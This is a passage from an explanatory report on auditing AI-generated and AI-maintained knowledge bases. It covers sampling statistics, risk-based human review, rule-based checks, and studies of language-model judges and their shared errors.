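That speed doesn't show how many decisions were right, and on 24 April 2026 Grokipedia stopped processing edits without an announcement. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting on the pages that DiResta and Robertson sampled, including the simple update that SpaceX had gone public in June. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stop and found no change to the text of any article. The record of earlier decisions had become unreliable too, because after a mass rewrite in March the site showed many accepted edits as rejected.

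Grokipedia resumed checking pages and processing suggestions by the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reports that a new version of the site followed. DiResta and Robertson could not establish why it had stopped, so the case offers little evidence of what automated upkeep costs while it runs. It does suggest that somebody has to notice when the upkeep stops, which is work that Karpathy's estimate omits. An analysis from March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT and other AI systems, so outdated pages could also mislead people who never visited the site.

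## What can sampling and software take over from human reviewers?

A team with 10,000 documents and time to check 1,000 has to decide which to read. It can pick them at random to estimate how many of the others are faulty, or use software to pick those most likely to be faulty and remove more faulty documents. Software can also run some checks on all 10,000 without any human reading.

### Random audits

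Suppose a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen documents and finds no faults. If a share *p* of the corpus is faulty, the chance that all *n* documents are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 documents this is 0.99%, so the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same formula gave the 13% bound for the 22 clean answers in the Japanese cancer study. If the audit of 300 finds one fault, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and if it finds three, to about 2.6%.

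The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. At the illustrative $20 per check, an audit of 300 documents costs $6,000 whether the corpus has 10,000 documents or ten million. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, however, takes about 3,000 clean checks, which would cost about $60,000.

An audit that finds no faults can still miss many faulty documents. At a fault rate just under 1%, a corpus of 10,000 documents contains nearly 100 faulty ones, and the audit doesn't show where they are. They may also be concentrated in one place. If 50 of the corpus's 200 pages on drug doses are wrong and everything else is right, the overall fault rate is only 0.5%, and an audit of 300 documents has a 22% chance of finding no faults. A team that worries about doses should therefore draw a separate sample from those pages.

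The bound also assumes that the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor catches only 80% of faults, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The estimate omits any kind of error that the auditor never recognises.

### An audit of a model-written encyclopedia

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, without any documents to search. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them. According to their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), the public audit covers 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects, or about one article in 650.

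GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, checked the articles. It split each one into at most ten short claims. Software then searched for evidence using only the name of the article's subject, so that the article's wording couldn't influence the results. The evidence came from Wikipedia or from a list of 133 selected websites. The model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.

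The main estimate comes from a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects, and for those it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Some of the unsettled claims are surely true and others invented, so the share of false claims could be from about 1% to 32%. Better evidence would narrow that range much more than a larger sample would.

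The average also hides a steep decline in support as the models moved away from their first subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They chose new subjects by following links from their own earlier articles. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims it could be compared with one link away from Bush, but only 56% six links away. The share it contradicted never rose above 2%.

Thousands of claims are also less evidence than they seem, because claims from the same article tend to be right or wrong together. In another of the samples, the share of supported claims varied between articles with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If the 567 articles varied as much, the margin of error on the 68.4% would be

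1.96 × 29/√567 ≈ 2.4 points,

which is twice the margin for the same number of unrelated claims. An auditor with a fixed budget usually learns more from a few claims in many documents than from many claims in a few.

### Reviewing the riskiest documents

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 documents are faulty. Software flags 1,000 documents for review, including 70% of the faulty ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the faulty documents they read, and each document they read costs $20 to review.

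| | Review everything | Review flagged documents | Review a random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty documents the reviewers see | 300 | 210 | 30 |
| Faulty documents removed | 240 | 168 | 24 |
| Faulty documents left | 60 | 132 | 276 |
| Cost per faulty document removed | $833 | $119 | $833 |

Reviewing only the flagged documents removes 70% as many faults as full review for a tenth of the work. The flagged documents have a fault rate of 21%, well above the illustrative 5% at which a review becomes worthwhile, while the rest have a rate of 1%. If the team has time for another 1,000 reviews, it can give the flagged documents to a second reviewer. Two reviewers who make mistakes independently would remove about 202 of the 210 faults in those documents.

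If the team reads only the flagged documents, it will miss the 90 faulty ones that the software passed, however carefully it reads. It also can't tell whether the software really finds 70% of the faults. A random audit of 300 unflagged documents would include about three faulty ones if the software finds 70%, and about seven if it finds only 30%. Chance can hide the difference between such small numbers, so the team should combine the results of several audits.

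Many systems use a model's stated confidence to decide what people should see, and how well this works varies between models. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One task was to decide whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence in it, and a policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

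GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Chatrath and colleagues chose each policy on one set of cases and tested it on another. Teams setting a cutoff for their own documents should do the same, because a cutoff looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

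When deciding what people should review, the harm an error could do matters as well as its likelihood. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on how batteries age, sets a separate confidence cutoff for each group of fields. People almost always review a battery's chemistry and capacity, while the software accepts more of the descriptive details on its own. People also confirm what each column of a data file means before the software converts the file, because a wrong mapping is much harder to fix afterwards.

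*Plant Memory* (2026), which extracts facts about equipment failures from factories' maintenance records, shows reviewers the lowest-confidence facts first, each with the text it came from. Reviewers can also approve all facts above a chosen confidence level at once. This saves a lot of time, but it lets through any errors to which the model assigned high confidence.

### Rules that need no model

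Some faults are visible from dates, links and labels alone. A simple program can look for them in every document every night, and it gives the same result each time.

| Rule | What the program compares | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| No expired documents | The expiry date with today's date | A policy that changed before its expiry date |
| No claims without sources | Each claim with its list of citations | A citation that doesn't support the claim |
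| No unresolved contradictions | The list of open contradiction reports with the pages they name | A contradiction that nobody has reported |
| No new numbers | The numbers in a note with those in its source | A correct number attached to the wrong thing |

The third rule works only after a person or another program reports the contradiction. If documents store key facts in separate fields, a program can find some contradictions itself. For the online shop, it could list every current document for UK orders whose refund period differs from the one in the returns policy. That list would have included the delivery page that still mentioned 60 days, provided the page stored the period in a field and not just in a sentence.

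A rule can also identify missing knowledge. *Plant Memory* writes a question for the staff when a machine has failed at least twice in the same way and fewer than half of those failures have a confident or verified cause. It suggests asking the technician who has worked on those failures most often.

Rules can also correct some of a model's mistakes. In the audit of the encyclopedia, GPT-4.1 nano sometimes labelled a claim as refuted but wrote in its explanation that the evidence did not mention the claim. A program searched the explanations for such phrases and changed the label to insufficient evidence when it found one. This affected 2.3% of the refuted claims.

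A statement can break a rule and still be true. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, describe a rule that removes the statement "DBpedia uses CoreNLP". DBpedia, a database, is classed as a material, and CoreNLP, a language-processing tool, is classed as a method. The rule doesn't allow a material to use a method. But the statement could be a clumsy but accurate summary of a paper in which somebody ran CoreNLP on DBpedia. Where wrongly deleting a statement would cause serious problems, the program can send such cases to a person.

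### Checking a computer science knowledge graph

Tsaneva and colleagues also measured what a model and a person each add to existing software. They worked with a knowledge graph, a collection of short statements that link two things, such as "text classification includes text processing". Software had extracted its 41 million statements from 6.7 million computer science papers and filtered them with rules like the one above and with a classifier, a program trained to tell plausible statements from implausible ones. About a third of the statements the classifier removed were correct, and about a third of those it kept were wrong.

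The test used 3,600 statements that three senior researchers had judged. As in the PolitiFact study, F1 combines precision (here, the share of accepted statements that are correct) and recall (the share of correct statements the system accepts). The team simulated the human reviewer by picking one of the three researchers' verdicts at random. They then repeated the test on 600 of the statements with four new reviewers, all advanced PhD researchers.

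The table gives precision, recall and F1 in that order, in percent.

| Final check | Simulated reviewer | Statements reviewed | New reviewers | Statements reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software only | 75 / 79 / 77 | 0 | 73 / 77 / 75 | 0 |
| GPT-4o checks everything the software accepts | 87 / 62 / 72 | 0 | 85 / 59 / 70 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides on statements from few papers | 74 / 87 / 80 | 0 | 74 / 85 / 79 | 0 |
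| A person decides when Claude and the classifier disagree | 78 / 86 / 82 | 444 | 75 / 83 / 79 | 75 |
| A person checks everything the software accepts | 93 / 71 / 81 | 1,800 | 81 / 42 / 56 | 300 |

In the simulation, adding GPT-4o as a final check raised precision by 12 percentage points but lowered F1 by 5. Asking a person only about disagreements, which made up 12% of the statements, raised F1 by 5 points.

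F1 gives equal weight to losing a correct statement and accepting a wrong one, which may not suit an organisation that mainly wants to prevent fabrication. GPT-4o's check cut the share of wrong statements among those accepted from 25% to 13%, but it also rejected about a fifth of the correct statements that the software had been accepting. Whether the result is better with the check depends on how reliably a model abstains when a statement it needs is missing.

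The results from the new reviewers seem to weaken the case for human review. Their decisions on disagreements raised F1 from 75% to 79%, but Claude reached 79% without them. When they checked everything, they rejected nearly half of the correct statements that the software had accepted. The simulation was bound to favor human review, because the simulated reviewer's verdict was one of the three used to determine the right answer. The new reviewers were also less experienced than the senior researchers, and may have applied a stricter standard without being wrong. Either way, human reviewers added little here beyond what a second, different kind of software could do.

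### Mandatory approval in a company knowledge base

*Mitigating Knowledge Entropy*, a proposal presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies some of these ideas to a company's internal articles. Such collections fill up with outdated, overlapping and contradictory pages because nobody has time to maintain them. The proposed system keeps the search that employees use separate from the process that changes the articles. When new information arrives, the system finds the articles on the subject and decides in several steps what to do, such as updating an article or drafting a new one. A person must approve each change.

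Each expert decision also updates a reliability score for the AI's work, which helps reviewers decide what to check first. In use at one company, the system raised the accuracy of decisions about what to do from 65.7% to 88.2%, cut the time needed to write an article by 75%, and saved an estimated $430,000 a year.

None of these figures measures fabrication, because a system can correctly decide to update an article and then write a false update. At 88.2% accuracy, about one decision in eight is still wrong, and the value of human approval depends on how many of those errors the approvers notice. A high reliability score could make errors harder to notice by encouraging automation bias.

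### Checkers that share the writer's errors

Having models check other models' work without human approvers would be much cheaper. Using several checkers seems especially safe. If three checkers each miss 30% of faults, and do so independently, only 2.7% of faults get past all three.

Language models are unlikely to be that independent, because they learn from much of the same text. *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, argues that similarity between models undermines the independence that makes voting work. It adds that discussion between the agents doesn't solve this, because models tend to agree with each other too readily.

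Suppose 20 of 100 faults are common misconceptions shared by every model, and each checker misses 10 of the other 80. Each still misses 30% of the faults. But now all three miss the same 20, so the second and third checkers remove very little risk. Tencent's Error Book can have this problem wherever one language model judges another's output. The disagreements in the knowledge graph study were useful, probably because the classifier and the language model work so differently.

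### Three judges and the same answers

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to repair faulty answers. Software split 916 answers into claims and looked for those that the source didn't support. It then deleted them, replaced them with text from the source or rewrote them. Three models checked each repaired answer for remaining unsupported content. After rewriting, Qwen 2.5 found some in 65.2% of the answers, Llama 3.1 in 70.5% and Gemma 2 in 97.7%.

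The judges were far too strict. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the original answers, but the three models passed only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3% of these. The 176 answers were unusually difficult, because another model had already wrongly flagged all of them. Even so, a team that used Gemma to approve answers would have had almost nothing left to publish.

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion leaving the least unsupported content. The judges seem more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for measuring a fabrication rate. Even those comparisons need care, because deletion also removed more than a third of the text.

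If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the measured rate. Suppose the judge flags a share *d* of faulty items and a share *f* of sound ones. If a share *p* of all items is faulty, the judge flags

*m* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and therefore

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If a judge flags 90% of faulty documents, 10% of sound ones and 12% of all documents, the estimated fault rate, corrected for the judge's errors, is 2.5%. This correction fails when the judge flags faulty and sound documents at similar rates. Gemma flagged about 99.6% of the faulty original answers and 97.7% of the sound ones, so a change of one percentage point in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by more than 50 points.

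### Facts newer than the judge

A model that judges answers may also have trouble with facts it never learned. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) tested wikis that a program keeps up to date from a stream of financial news. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about recent events with and without a wiki, then rated the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers. The events were newer than its training data, so the wikis should have helped. But the answers written without a wiki received the highest average rating, 3.97. The lowest, 3.45, went to answers written with the best-informed wiki, whose contents the researcher chose knowing which news would turn out to matter.

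Huerta concludes that the judge rewarded fluent, confident answers over accurate ones. This is plausible, but nobody checked the answers by hand, and a small model may actually have answered worse when given a prompt full of dense financial detail. When Huerta repeated the test with recent Wikipedia edits, the result reversed, with answers averaging 3.80 without a wiki and 4.74 with the best-informed wiki. A team that had run only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its wiki without noticing.

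### Are newer checkers good enough?

The judges in both studies are open models from 2024, and one is very small. Newer checkers may be better, and some evidence from 2026 supports this. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of GPT-4.1 nano's verdicts on the encyclopedia, 33 of each kind. The person agreed with 87.9% of them overall and with the same share of the "supported" verdicts. Part of the improvement may come from the task, since comparing one short claim with the evidence is easier than judging a whole answer.

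Agreement was lowest for refuted claims, reported as 81.8%, though the totals published with that figure imply at most 73%. The more serious problem is that false claims are rare. If 12% of the "supported" verdicts are wrong, they make up about 8% of all claims in the audit, several times the 1.2% that the model marked as refuted. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the errors largely cancel out. They do in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but the real audit had far more "supported" verdicts than others. Applying the sample's error rates to the audit would lower the share of supported claims from 68% to about 60–62%. This correction is rough because the sample had only 33 verdicts of each kind.

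Access to evidence may matter more than a newer model. *TRACE* (2026), a system that fills in missing details in product catalogues, has a second model check each proposed entry before saving it. The checker can search the web when it receives too little evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. The system blocks entries that fail and sends uncertain ones to a person. It also saves some entries the checker could not verify, which keeps the catalogue fuller but risks publishing invented details. A hospital using this design for drug doses would want to send those unverified entries to a person too.

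In the READY results, two current systems with the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review, so being recent is not enough reason to trust a model. An organisation can test a checker much as it tests human reviewers, by adding known errors to the documents being checked. It should also include documents that experts have confirmed are sound, because Gemma would have passed a test that contained only errors. The organisation has to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model, because the old values of *d* and *f* no longer apply.
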